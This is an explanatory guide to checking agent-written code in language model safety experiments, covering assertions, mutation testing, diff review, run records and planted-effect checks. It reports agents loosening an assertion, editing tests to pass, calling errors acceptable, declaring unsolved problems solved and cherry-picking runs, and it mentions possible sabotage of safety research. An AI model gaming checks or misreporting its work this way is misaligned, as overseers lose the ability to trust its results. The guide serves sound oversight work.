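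SpecBench tasks have detailed specifications, and most are much larger than an experiment script, so the results are weak evidence of how often a 500-line pipeline is wrong. They do show that code with a perfect score on visible tests can be of almost any quality. A small gap between visible and held-out scores doesn't prove correctness either, since the held-out tests are a limited sample.

### Invariants for safety experiments

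The tests described so far need a known output. An invariant is a relation that must hold in correct code, so it can check steps where the right answer is unknown. In a post for Fred Hutch, Matsen recommends reading the papers and documentation behind a dataset for facts that must remain true, such as how many sequences the output should contain and how many mutations each may have. He then writes these facts into the full pipeline as assertions, which stop the program if they are false. An assertion checks the real data on every run, whereas a separate test checks only its own small inputs.

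Four relations cover many common faults in language model experiments. The code lines are in Python, with placeholder function names.

**Row counts at every join.** Step 6 matches model A's answers to model B's. A join can silently drop prompts that appear in only one table and produce extra rows for prompts that appear more than once, for example because the code retried a call and saved both answers.

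```python
joined = answers_a.merge(answers_b, on="prompt_id")
assert len(joined) == 200 and joined["prompt_id"].nunique() == 200
```

The second condition matters because if one prompt is missing and another appears twice, the table still has 200 rows but only 199 different prompts.

**Training and test sets share no items.** If some of the 200 prompts also appear in a fine-tuning dataset, the model trained on it may repeat an answer from its training, and the comparison no longer measures how the model behaves on new questions.

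```python
assert not set(finetuning_prompts) & set(evaluation_prompts)
```

This line finds only exact copies. Converting both sets to lower case and removing extra spaces finds a few more, but finding paraphrases requires a similarity search or manual review.

**Results should not change when batch order or padding changes.** Code usually runs several prompts through a model at once, in a batch, to save time. It pads the shorter prompts with meaningless tokens that the model is supposed to ignore. If the code handles padding wrongly, a prompt's score depends on which other prompts are in its batch. Another common fault is sorting prompts by length for speed without restoring the original order, which matches scores with the wrong prompts.

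```python
scores = score(prompts)
assert close(scores, score(prompts[::-1]).flip(0))
assert close(scores, torch.cat([score([p]) for p in prompts]))
```

The first assertion reverses the order and would expose the sorting fault. The second runs each prompt alone, without padding. `close` allows a small difference, called the tolerance, because computer arithmetic gives slightly different results for different batch sizes. The team should choose the tolerance before looking at the differences. The check works for scores that a model computes directly, such as the probability it gives to an answer, but not for sampled text, which varies from run to run.

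**An intervention designed to have no effect should leave the model's output unchanged.** Some safety experiments alter a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass along, while it runs. Steering adds a vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations. Activation patching replaces them with activations saved from another run. Steering with a strength of zero, or patching in the model's own activations from the same prompt, should produce the same output as running the model without the intervention.

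```python
assert close(logits(prompt, steer=0 * vector), logits(prompt))
assert close(logits(prompt, patch=own_activations), logits(prompt))
assert not close(logits(prompt, steer=10 * vector), logits(prompt))
```

Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token. The first two lines can catch a patch in the wrong position, or steering code that also makes other changes to the activations. They would also pass if the intervention never ran, so the third line checks that a strong vector changes the output. All three would still pass if the code steered layer 13 when the researcher meant layer 12. Comparing outputs can't show which layer the researcher meant, so someone has to read that line of code.

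### Property-based testing

A property-based test checks one relation on many generated inputs, whereas an ordinary test tries one input. With Hypothesis, a widely used Python library for this, the researcher describes what an input looks like and states a relation. The library generates 100 inputs by default, and if one breaks the relation, it searches for a simpler input that fails in the same way and prints it.

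For step 7, one such relation is that if both models receive identical verdicts on every prompt, the difference between their rates is zero and so is its standard error:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.booleans(), min_size=1))
def test_identical_verdicts(verdicts):
    difference, standard_error = compare(verdicts, verdicts)
    assert difference == 0 and standard_error == 0
```

The correct formula for paired answers passes the test because *b* and *c*, the numbers of prompts where only one model's answer is misaligned, are both zero. The textbook formula for unrelated samples fails even on a list of two prompts with one misaligned answer, where it gives a standard error of 50 percentage points. The test therefore catches the error that would have changed the result in the team's abstract, without the researcher needing to know the true rates.

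A test can only find bugs that break the relation it checks. Swapping the two models should reverse the sign of the difference and leave the standard error unchanged, but both formulas satisfy this relation, so checking it can't tell them apart. For step 5, a good relation is that if a reply contains the verdict "true", the parser may return "misaligned" or an error wherever the test cuts the reply short, but never "not misaligned." The faulty parser breaks this relation almost immediately.

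Dan Luu argues for doing most testing this way in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. His view comes from about a decade at Centaur, a processor design company. Centaur had no unit tests, almost no hand-written tests, and no code review by default. About 1,000 machines ran tests constantly for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and roughly 80% of those machines generated and ran new tests. By Luu's account, the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

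His main argument is that a thousand different tests are more likely to find a bug than the same test run a thousand times, which is what most software companies do when they rerun a fixed suite after every change. He considers randomized testing well suited to coding agents because they write more code than people can review. In his comparison with asking a model to look for bugs, randomized testing on average found more bugs, sooner and with fewer false alarms.

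This is one programmer's experience, not a controlled comparison, and Centaur devoted about half its effort to testing. Luu says far less effort is already worthwhile, but he also reports problems when agents write the random tests. As of June 2026, a model-written generator would find real bugs in most projects within minutes, yet its coverage was "curiously bad." Without detailed directions from a person, the models were poor at deciding how to vary the inputs and at combining the conditions that together trigger a bug. He has not managed to build a loop of agents that keeps improving its tests without outside feedback, such as occasional human input or reports from users, and research code has few users.

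Randomized testing is also limited to checking relations someone has written down. Random programs can expose almost any design fault in a processor because every instruction has a documented correct result, but nobody has documented the correct misalignment rate of a new model. No generated input will reveal that the judge prompt contains the wrong question or that the 200 prompts are unrepresentative. Ten thousand random replies for the parser take a few seconds on a laptop, while ten thousand random inputs for step 4 require ten thousand paid calls to the judge model. In the example pipeline, the method fits steps 5 to 7 best.

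### Mutation testing

A passing test suite may be too weak to catch any errors. Barnes points out that unit tests confirm what the code does but don't show that wrong code would fail, though developers often assume they do both. Mutation testing checks this by breaking the code on purpose and seeing whether the tests fail. Barnes prefers the name "falsification test" because the changes are deliberate and "mutation" suggests chance. He thinks the method is especially important when one agent writes the code and the tests and then judges whether the tests are good enough.

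The procedure is simple:

1. Run the tests on the unchanged code. They must all pass.
2. Make one small change that should matter, such as turning a `<` into a `>`.
3. Run the tests again. If at least one fails, the tests caught the breakage. If all pass, the breakage survived.
4. Restore the code and repeat with a different change.
5. Read the survivors. Some are harmless, meaning that the changed code always gives the same result as the original.
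6. Write new tests for the rest.

The mutation score, as *Test vs Mutant* (2026) defines it, is the share of breakages that make a test fail. Suppose the team applies 20 breakages to the scoring function in step 7, and the tests catch 13. The raw score is 13 out of 20, or 65%. A researcher then reads the seven survivors:

| Surviving breakage | Effect |
|---|---|
| (*b* − *c*)² becomes (*c* − *b*)² | None, the square is the same |
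| The check for "zero prompts" becomes "zero or fewer" | None, a count is never negative |
| 1.96 becomes 1.64 | The interval is too narrow |
| The term (*b* − *c*)²/*n* disappears | The interval is slightly too wide |
| The formula for unrelated samples replaces the paired one | The interval is too wide |
| The two ends of the interval change places | The lower limit is above the upper one |
| Unreadable replies count as "not misaligned" | The rates are too low |

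Two of the seven surviving faults are harmless, so the tests caught 13 of the 18 real faults, or 72%. The list of survivors is more useful than the percentage. Four of the five real faults that survived concern the interval, which suggests that the tests check only the rates. One new test based on the earlier hand calculation, with its interval of 0.9 to 11.1 points, could catch all four, because each moves at least one end of the interval by more than a tolerance of 0.05 points. A second new test, with one unreadable reply, would catch the fifth.

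Tools such as mutmut and cosmic-ray make the breakages automatically by applying fixed rules. Agents can also write them, and Barnes cites a recent analysis which found that language models produce breakages closer to real bugs than rule-based tools. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) also gives the model the existing tests, so that it can look for faults those tests would miss. The experiment used short Python problems that have both a small and a much larger test suite. A breakage that passes the small suite but fails the large one is a real fault that the small suite missed.

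A research team has no larger suite to consult, so a person must decide which of the surviving changes are harmless. No program can do this reliably in every case because, as *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes, the problem is undecidable. Harmless changes are usually a small share of the total, though, and in a short scoring function most are easy to recognize. Time is a larger problem, since every breakage requires another run of the tests, and Barnes expects this to be the slowest part of a thorough test suite. He also warns that two breakages tested at once in the same copy of the code can interfere with each other, so parallel runs need separate copies. Short functions that determine the result and don't call a model are a sensible place to start.

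Mutation testing starts from code that already passes its tests, so it can miss a bug that is also built into the tests. Suppose the agent used the wrong formula for the interval and wrote a test that expects the resulting −0.6 to 12.6 points. The test would pass and would catch most changes to the wrong formula, so the mutation score would be high. For this reason, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, consider mutation testing inapplicable for finding bugs already in the code. In their study of more than 100,000 model-written tests, coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, was also an unreliable sign of whether tests could find such bugs. Both measures were more informative when the code was already correct. A high mutation score therefore adds to the evidence that the code is correct only if the expected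 values came from outside the code.

### When the test is wrong

Tests contain errors, like other code. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) ran tests written by three AI tools on existing solutions to a set of standard programming problems and recorded 151 errors. All three tools wrote some tests with wrong expected values. Those tools are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. People who write expected values by hand also make mistakes.

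An agent given a wrong test may damage correct code to pass it. This was a risk in HelixForge, one of the projects that Li and colleagues collected, where a faulty audit led the agents to change the main program. The audit measured strand balance, which is how evenly the data represent the two strands of the DNA. It raised a false alarm because of downsampling, a step that keeps only part of the data. The team concluded that it had to determine whether each failing test showed an error in the program or rested on a wrong assumption.

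The same problem can arise in the example pipeline. The assertion that the joined table has 200 rows is wrong if the team has decided to exclude prompts that either model refused to answer. An agent told only to make all checks pass could then fill in the missing rows with a default verdict, so the assertion would cause the error it was meant to catch.

When a check fails, the researcher should therefore examine one failing case by hand before asking the agent to fix anything, and then tell it whether to change the code or the test. At Centaur, one or two engineers sorted new failures, rejected false alarms and repaired the test generator that produced them. In a small research team, that job falls to whoever wrote the specification. The agent can gather the evidence, but if it is also allowed to edit the tests, it can make the check pass by changing whichever is easier, the code or the test,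 and only the list of changed files will show that it did.

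## Reading the diff and the raw outputs

Besides edited tests, a diff can reveal choices the agent made without asking and that no test covers. But an agent's diff is often too long to read every part with equal care. Git, which most teams use to record versions of their code, lists changed files alphabetically by default, so the most important lines may come last.

### An order for reading a long diff

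No published study seems to compare ways of reading a diff. The order below follows from the errors described so far. It starts with changes that could undermine the other checks, then covers changes in the data the pipeline uses, and ends with the formula.

| Order | What to read | Examples from the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Files the task did not call for | A new version of the plotting script, when the task concerned the judge |
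| 2 | Edited tests and thresholds | A deleted assertion, a wider tolerance, a test marked "skip" |
| 3 | Data selection and splits | `prompts[:50]`, a new random seed, a different prompt file |
| 4 | Joins and filters | `merge`, `dropna`, `drop_duplicates`, any condition that removes rows |
| 5 | Changed defaults | Another judge model, a shorter length limit for answers |
| 6 | Exception handling | `except`, or a value that replaces a missing reply |
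| 7 | The metric | The denominator, the interval formula, the labels that count as misaligned |

`git diff --stat` lists the changed files and the number of lines changed in each. A researcher can compare that list with the task in a minute, without reading any code. If the list includes an unexpected file, the researcher should find out why the agent changed it. The change may be legitimate, because an edit in one file can require an edit in another.

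Tests come next because a report that all tests pass means little until the researcher knows whether the agent changed them. Removed lines matter as much as added ones, since a deleted assertion shows up in the diff but not in the new version of the file.

Items 3 to 6 are easier to find than to judge. Most involve a few recognizable words, so the researcher can search the diff for them and read the lines around each match. The metric is usually short enough to read in full, but it comes last because the researcher can't judge the formula without knowing which rows go into it. This order is for a first pass, and the researcher may also need to read every line of the steps that determine the result.

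### Asking for smaller changes

Reading a diff is much easier if the agent delivers its work in pieces. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that others review before it joins the main code. The programmer Simon Willison, who blogs about coding with language models, recommends several small pull requests over one big one. He says a coding agent can easily split its work into separate commits, which are saved versions of the project, each with an identifier and a message. He also warns that agents write convincing descriptions of their pull requests, so a person has to review the description too.

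For the example pipeline, the instruction might read:

> Send the judge calls in parallel. Change only `judge.py`, and ask me before changing anything else. Put moved or renamed code in its own commit, with no change in behavior. Commit each change in behavior separately, and say in the commit message which reported numbers it could affect.

Putting moved code in its own commit saves the most reading. That commit shouldn't change the program's output, so the researcher can run the old and new versions on the same saved inputs and compare the output files, as the HI.SIM project did. If the files match, hundreds of lines may need only a quick look.

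An agent that has produced one long diff can still split it into smaller commits. The researcher should then check that the files after the last commit exactly match those the original diff produced, since the agent may have changed something while splitting.

### A join that drops 30 prompts

Suppose the team asks the agent to speed up step 4 by sending the judge calls in parallel. In the latest run, model B returned an empty answer to 30 of the 200 prompts. Under the team's specification, an empty answer counts as not misaligned, because the user saw nothing harmful, and all 200 prompts stay in the comparison. The judge has nothing to label for those 30 prompts, so B's table of verdicts has 170 rows and A's has 200.

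The agent returns a diff of 420 lines:

| File | Changed lines | Part of the task? |
|---|---|---|
| `README.md` | 40 | Yes, it describes the new option |
| `config.yaml` | 3 | Yes, it sets the number of parallel calls |
| `judge.py` | 236 | Yes |
| `plot.py` | 31 | No |
| `tables.py` | 14 | No |
| `tests/test_judge.py` | 96 | Yes |

A reviewer who starts with the unexpected files has only 45 lines to read, including these four, while one who reads from the top reaches `tables.py` after 310 lines. A minus sign marks a line the agent removed, and a plus sign marks one it added.

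```diff
- joined = verdicts_a.merge(verdicts_b, on="prompt_id", how="outer")
- assert len(joined) == 200
+ joined = verdicts_a.merge(verdicts_b, on="prompt_id")
+ assert len(joined) > 0
```

The old code used an outer join, which keeps every prompt that appears in either table. The next line, which the agent didn't change, labels the resulting gaps "no answer." In pandas, the Python library used here for tables, `merge` performs an inner join by default. An inner join keeps only the prompts that appear in both tables, so it drops the 30 prompts and leaves no gaps for the next line to label.

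Suppose that model A gave misaligned answers to 10 of those 30 prompts. The result then changes as follows:

| | All 200 prompts | After the inner join, 170 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, misaligned answers | 32 (16.0%) | 22 (12.9%) |
| Model B, misaligned answers | 20 (10.0%) | 20 (11.8%) |
| Difference, in points | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 0.9 to 11.1 | −3.7 to 6.1 |

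B's rate rises because the same 20 misaligned answers are now divided by 170. A's rate falls because ten of its misaligned answers disappear with the dropped prompts. This is plausible because the prompts that make one model return nothing may be the ones that draw a harmful answer from the other. The team would report no clear difference between the models.

To see the mistake in the new line, a reader has to know that B left 30 prompts unanswered and that the specification counts them. Without that context, the line looks correct. It is the usual way to match two tables in pandas, and the word "inner" doesn't appear in it. A paired comparison needs the same prompts for both models, and both rates use the same denominator. A test with a small made-up table would pass if every prompt in it had two answers. If the team had decided to compare only prompts that both models answered, the inner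 join would be right, and the team would need to say that the rates cover 170 prompts.

The edited assertion is easier to spot. A reviewer who doesn't understand joins can still ask why a check for exactly 200 rows became a check for more than zero. The old assertion would have stopped the program when it found only 170 rows, which is probably why the agent loosened it.

### Tying a number to its run

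Even a careful reading of the code says nothing about a number that came from a different version of it. Agents edit and rerun scripts many times in a session, so the figure in the final summary may come from an earlier run. Willison (2025), in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, argues that the person who submits a change is accountable for it and should include evidence that it works. For a reported number, that evidence is a record of the run that produced it:

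- The commit, with confirmation that the folder contained no unsaved edits when the run started.
- The exact command, including the settings file and the random seed.
- The saved outputs of every step, including the models' raw answers and the judge's raw replies.

The script should write this record itself at the start and end of each run. If the agent types it into a summary instead, the record is only as reliable as the agent's other claims. Dates are a useful cross-check, because verdicts saved before the last change to the parser must have come from an earlier version of it.

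The researcher then reruns the analysis in a fresh copy of the project at the recorded commit, outside the agent's session. Steps 5 to 8 involve no sampling, so running them on the saved raw replies should reproduce the reported rates exactly. This takes seconds and costs nothing. Steps 2 and 4 make paid calls to language models, whose replies usually vary between runs, so a full repeat of the sampling could move each rate by a few points even if nothing is wrong. Repeating the calls for 20 prompts is cheaper and still shows whether the code calls the intended models and gets similar replies.

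Researchers can also count the entries in the saved files. The example should have 400 answers but only 370 judge replies, because 30 of the answers are empty. Someone who expected 400 replies and sees 370 will ask about the missing 30 before looking at any code.

The record should cover all the runs, not only the one in the summary. Ding and colleagues' failure cases include a result that a system picked from many attempts after seeing them, and they want reviewers to be able to inspect the rule for choosing results. If the agent analyzed the data nine times with different filters and reported the version with the clearest difference, that version's commit, command and outputs would all match, but the result would still be misleading.

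### Reading raw outputs next to their scores

The diff shows what the code does to the data, but to see what the data look like, a researcher has to read some of the models' answers together with the labels the pipeline gave them. A good spreadsheet for this has one row for each of the 400 planned answers, with columns for the prompt, the answer, the judge's full reply, the parsed label and whether the row reached the final table.

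The researcher should draw the sample with their own random seed, because an agent asked for typical examples may choose clear-cut ones. It also helps to hide the label column and write down one's own labels first, because a visible label is easy to agree with.

The sample must come from the full list of planned answers, because filtering has already removed the empty ones from the final table. In the example, a random 30 of the 400 planned answers would include at least one of B's empty answers about nine times in ten, and the sheet would show that its row never reached the final table.

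Reading also exposes problems that nobody thought to test for, which can occur even when every label is in the right format. For example, a model's answers may all stop mid-sentence because the length limit is too low, or the judge's explanations may be about the harmful question instead of the answer.

A random sample with no wrong labels only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true share of wrong labels is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases are all labeled correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate compatible with such a sample at 95% confidence. For 30 cases, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.

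| Cases read, all correct | Error rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If one of the 30 labels is wrong, the limit rises to about 15%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to plan how many pieces of research an auditor should examine. If 10% have a fault, the auditor needs to examine 22 chosen at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty piece, and 44 for 99%.

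An error rate of 10% would be serious in the example, because it would mean 40 wrong labels among 400 answers when the pipeline found only 52 misaligned answers. The researcher can do better by reading all 52, which takes an hour or two and catches every harmless answer that the judge wrongly flagged. The remaining 348 answers need a random sample to look for misaligned answers that the judge missed. If a sample of 30 contains none, the group could still contain up to about 30, which is more than model B's count of 20. If a sample of 100 contains none, the limit falls to about 9.

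### What reading finds that tests miss

No study seems to have measured how many errors a person finds by reading safety experiments. The closest evidence comes from product software, where METR compared tests with manual review in August 2025. It gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each task had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's code passed those developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see, 38% of the time.

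METR staff then read 15 of the pull requests, one per task. None was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the hidden tests, and METR sorted their faults into types:

| Fault | Among the 4 that passed the tests |
|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 4 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 |
| Other problems of code quality | 2 |

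METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a pull request that had passed its tests. Most of that work would matter little for an experiment script that a team runs twice, since documentation and formatting don't change the misalignment rates. The one wrong function would matter in such a script, but one case in four is too few to estimate a rate. The model is also old now, the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

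A larger follow-up fixed several of these weaknesses. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by agents, without knowing who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports in which automated tests decide whether a fix works. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After METR adjusted for this, about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests would still not have been merged.

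Maintainers rejected some changes for style and others because they didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code. METR let them reject a change for any of these reasons, so "half" is not the share of changes with wrong code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is about a year old. Experienced maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted, so a second reader may well reach a different verdict on the same code.

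### Review under load

Reviewers can check code by reading it only if they have time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The researchers attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their preferred estimate, which removes changes that affected the whole company in a given month, is a factor of 1.46.

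The number of people reviewing grew more slowly than the work, and the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and to have approved the extra pull requests with little review.

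The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that many defects and maintenance problems don't lead to a reversal. The evidence is even weaker for research code, because few users would notice a wrong misalignment rate. The study also covers only one company, which was eager to adopt AI.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Among regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted nearly tripled between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. The drop in both groups is consistent with reviewers having more code to read in the same amount of time, though cleaner code could also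 explain part of it.

### Whether people should read the code at all

Bodkin and colleagues consider a person's approval of AI-written work meaningless if that person doesn't understand the work. They propose comprehension audits for the companies that build the most capable models. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research and require the people responsible for it to explain the design, the code's behavior and the research decisions without help from an AI. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until they could show they understood it. No company has tried this yet.

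Their first reason is that habits are already changing. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also point out that a flaw in research code can carry over into a trained model, where it may go unnoticed and correcting it requires training again. In safety research, a false finding that a model is harmless could also lead a company to release it, and the mistake might be discovered only after it caused harm. Rerunning the experiment until all the checks pass removes only errors that the checks can detect. And if a future model tried to sabotage safety research, it would be most likely to succeed in code that nobody reads.

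Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a move in the opposite direction in *Steps of AI Adoption*, which he posted in July 2026. As Bodkin and colleagues summarize it, at step 3 automatic reviews and control over what the agents receive replace most human review, and people intervene only when something goes wrong. At step 4, Claude itself starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands of them run at once. Cherny placed Anthropic at step 3, moving toward step 4. He says teams can move up if the agent can check its own work from end to end, and he advises them to establish that they can trust these checks before they automate more.

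Anthropic's own teams describe a less extreme practice. According to *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), the Claude Code team's bottleneck is now verification and review rather than writing code. Claude therefore handles style, bugs and tests, while people review legal questions, security-sensitive code and other matters that need an expert. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to software development with agents, likewise reserves human review for regulated and critical code. Anthropic sells the agent, so it benefits if customers find that they can read less code.

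Willison, who doesn't sell an agent, objects to the method of reading every line. In October, Willison (2025) suspected that a key skill was knowing when not to review every line closely, and said that this "feels deeply uncomfortable." The following August, Willison (2026) wrote that reading every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change. He cares that the person can instruct the agent confidently and then confirm that the change is right, whether by reading everything or in other ways. He still tells developers not to send colleagues code that they haven't reviewed themselves.

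The disagreement is largely about whether anything other than reading can show that a change is right. The dropped prompts support Willison's view. An assertion that the agent couldn't edit would have caught them in a second, while a person could read all 236 lines of `judge.py` without learning anything about the join. But a team can only write assertions for decisions it knows about. If the agent rewrote the judge prompt so that it asked about the question instead of the answer, every row count would still be right, and someone would have to read the prompt or the judge's replies to notice the mistake.

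Bodkin and colleagues ask that, for every important aspect of the work, at least one responsible person can explain it. They don't demand line-by-line reading either. In the example, someone on the team should be able to say, without asking the agent, how many prompts each rate covers, how the pipeline treats an empty answer and which formula produces the interval. A researcher who reads the diff starting with the riskiest changes and then checks the raw outputs can answer all three questions without reading all 420 lines.

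## Known-answer and planted-effect checks

A researcher who has read the diff and a sample of raw outputs may still misjudge how much a fault changes the final number. A known-answer check measures this directly by running the pipeline on an input whose correct output is already known and comparing the result with that output. OpenAI's summary of the field report by Li and colleagues lists answers established in advance with simulated data among the strongest checks in the report's eight projects. No published study seems to measure how well such checks work in safety experiments, so the cases below come from statistics, biology and physics.

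### The procedure

The check has four steps:

1. Choose an input with a known answer.
2. Write down the expected output and the tolerance.
3. Run the unchanged pipeline on that input, from end to end.
4. If the output is outside the tolerance, find the step that caused the gap.

Researchers have to set the tolerance before the run, because almost any gap between the output and the known answer can look harmless afterward. Philip Ewels, who contributed to the report by Li and colleagues, had agents combine fifteen quality-control tools for RNA sequencing data into one program, RustQC. RustQC's errors were mostly small differences in numbers and formatting. Ewels writes that the agent nearly always knew about them, but called them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" to try to finish the task.

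For a calculation without randomness, the tolerance can be zero or the size of a rounding error. Otherwise it needs a justification from outside the code. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Mishra-Sharma set an accuracy target of 0.1% because the two standard programs, CLASS and CAMB, typically agree with each other to about that level. A stricter target would have required the new program to match CLASS more closely than CAMB does.

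Step 3 should use the same command, settings and code as the real experiment, and change only the input file. An agent asked to add a known-answer check may instead write a shortened copy of the pipeline, with its own parser or a stand-in for the judge model. If the copy passes, that does not show that the code that produced the result works.

To trace a gap in step 4, the researcher compares the saved output of each step with what it should contain. The fault is in the first step whose output is wrong. Agents can do much of this work, but they sometimes stop too early. *Physics Is All You Need?*, a case study of an agent that wrote physics software under a physicist's supervision, documents 15 times the work needed correcting. The agent resolved ten itself by revising its code until tests with known answers passed. The tests missed three problems, which the agent treated as solved when the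 discrepancy had only shrunk. It spent 33 of 57 sessions adjusting coefficients in code whose structure could not represent the physics.

### Known cases, planted effects and null checks

A known-answer check runs the pipeline on a case whose answer is already available, for instance from a published paper or a hand calculation. In a planted-effect check, the researcher adds an effect of a chosen size to the data, and the pipeline should recover it. This catches code that loses or shrinks a real difference. A null check uses data without any effect to catch code that creates a false difference, so the pipeline should report none beyond what chance produces. A pipeline needs both planted-effect and null checks, because a function that always returns zero would pass every null check.

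The simplest known-answer check for a safety team is to reproduce a published result. Before comparing its own two models, the team runs the pipeline on the models and prompts from an earlier paper. Suppose that paper reports 20% misaligned answers on 200 prompts. Correct code will rarely give exactly 20% again, because the models' answers vary between runs. If the true rate is 20%, two separate runs will differ by up to about 8 points 95% of the time. A reproduced rate of 14% is therefore consistent with correct code, and a check with 200 prompts finds only large errors.

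A team can also train a model to show a behavior at a known rate. For example, it could fine-tune a model to add a fixed harmful sentence whenever a prompt contains a certain code word, then put the code word in 60 of 200 prompts. Training is imperfect, so the true rate may not be exactly 30%, but a text search for the sentence gives the exact count without a judge model. The pipeline should report the same count. This check takes a lot of resources, but it tests both sampling and scoring.

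Some safety experiments search a model's activations for a direction that separates two kinds of input, often by subtracting the average activations of one group from those of the other. To test such code, the researcher takes two groups that don't differ, adds a random direction to the saved activations of one group, and sees whether the code returns that direction. The match will not be perfect, because the two averages contain noise. Let *s* be the strength of the planted direction, *n* the number of items per group, and *d* the number of activation values per item. If each value varies independently with standard deviation σ, the cosine similarity between the planted and the recovered direction (1 for a perfect match, about 0 for unrelated directions) is roughly

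*s* / √(*s*² + 2*d*σ²/*n*).

With 4,096 values, 500 items per group and σ = 1, a direction of strength 10 gives a similarity of about 0.93, and one of strength 2 gives 0.44. A researcher who expected 1 would look for a bug that doesn't exist. Real activations are not independent, so the formula gives only a rough estimate. The check is still good at finding large mistakes. If the researcher planted the direction in the file for layer 12 and the code loads the file for layer 13, the similarity will be close to zero.

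A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, such as whether the model is answering honestly. The usual null check is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and measure its accuracy on the test items. With 1,000 test items split evenly between two classes, accuracy should be 50%, give or take 3 points. If the code scores the probe on its training items by mistake, accuracy will be close to 100% even with shuffled labels, because a linear probe with 4,096 inputs can fit almost any labeling of 2,000 training items.

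The same check can find items that appear in both the training and test sets, but only if every copy of an item gets the same shuffled label. If the code shuffles labels row by row, the copies get unrelated labels and the check misses the overlap.

### Planting misaligned answers

In the example pipeline, a planted effect would reveal that the parser counts every unreadable judge reply as "not misaligned." The team picks 400 clear cases from answers in earlier runs that two people have already labeled by hand. It assigns 200 to each model, with 100 misaligned answers for model A and 60 for model B, so the true difference in misalignment rates is 0.20. It saves these answers where step 2 normally writes its output and runs steps 3 to 8 unchanged.

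Suppose the judge's reply is unreadable for one in five answers, regardless of which model gave the answer or whether the answer is misaligned. The faulty parser then loses 20 of A's misaligned answers and 12 of B's.

| Quantity | Expected | Reported by the faulty pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Judge replies saved in step 4 | 400 | 400 |
| Model A, labeled misaligned in step 5 | 100 | 80 |
| Model B, labeled misaligned in step 5 | 60 | 48 |
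| Model A's rate | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model B's rate | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The judge may sometimes disagree with the human labels, so the team might allow two disagreements per model, or 0.01 in each rate. The gaps of 0.10 and 0.06 are far larger than that. All 400 replies arrived, and the label counts are already wrong after step 5, so the loss happened in that step. Both rates are exactly four fifths of their planted values, which suggests that something removes a fixed share of the misaligned answers. The team can then read the 32 mislabeled replies to see what they have in common.

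This check works because the counts are exact. If a script instead drew each answer at random, with a misalignment probability of 0.5 for model A and 0.3 for model B, the number of misaligned answers would vary from one dataset to the next, and even correct code would seldom report a difference of exactly 0.20. The standard error of the difference would be √(0.5 × 0.5/200 + 0.3 × 0.7/200), or 0.048, so the 95% margin would be about 0.09. The faulty pipeline's 0.16 is well within that margin of 0.20, so the check would catch the bug in only about one run in eight. Reducing the margin to 0.04, the size of the error, would take about 1,100 answers per model, and the check would still miss the bug half the time.

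The team can improve the random version by having the script record which answers it made misaligned, then comparing the pipeline's results with the actual counts rather than the probabilities. The team can also check each model's rate, not only the difference. Model A's reported rate would be around 0.40 instead of 0.50, so with a margin of 0.07 this check would catch the bug about four times in five. Checking the rates also helps with exact plants, because a fault that removed ten misaligned answers from each model would leave the difference at exactly 0.20.

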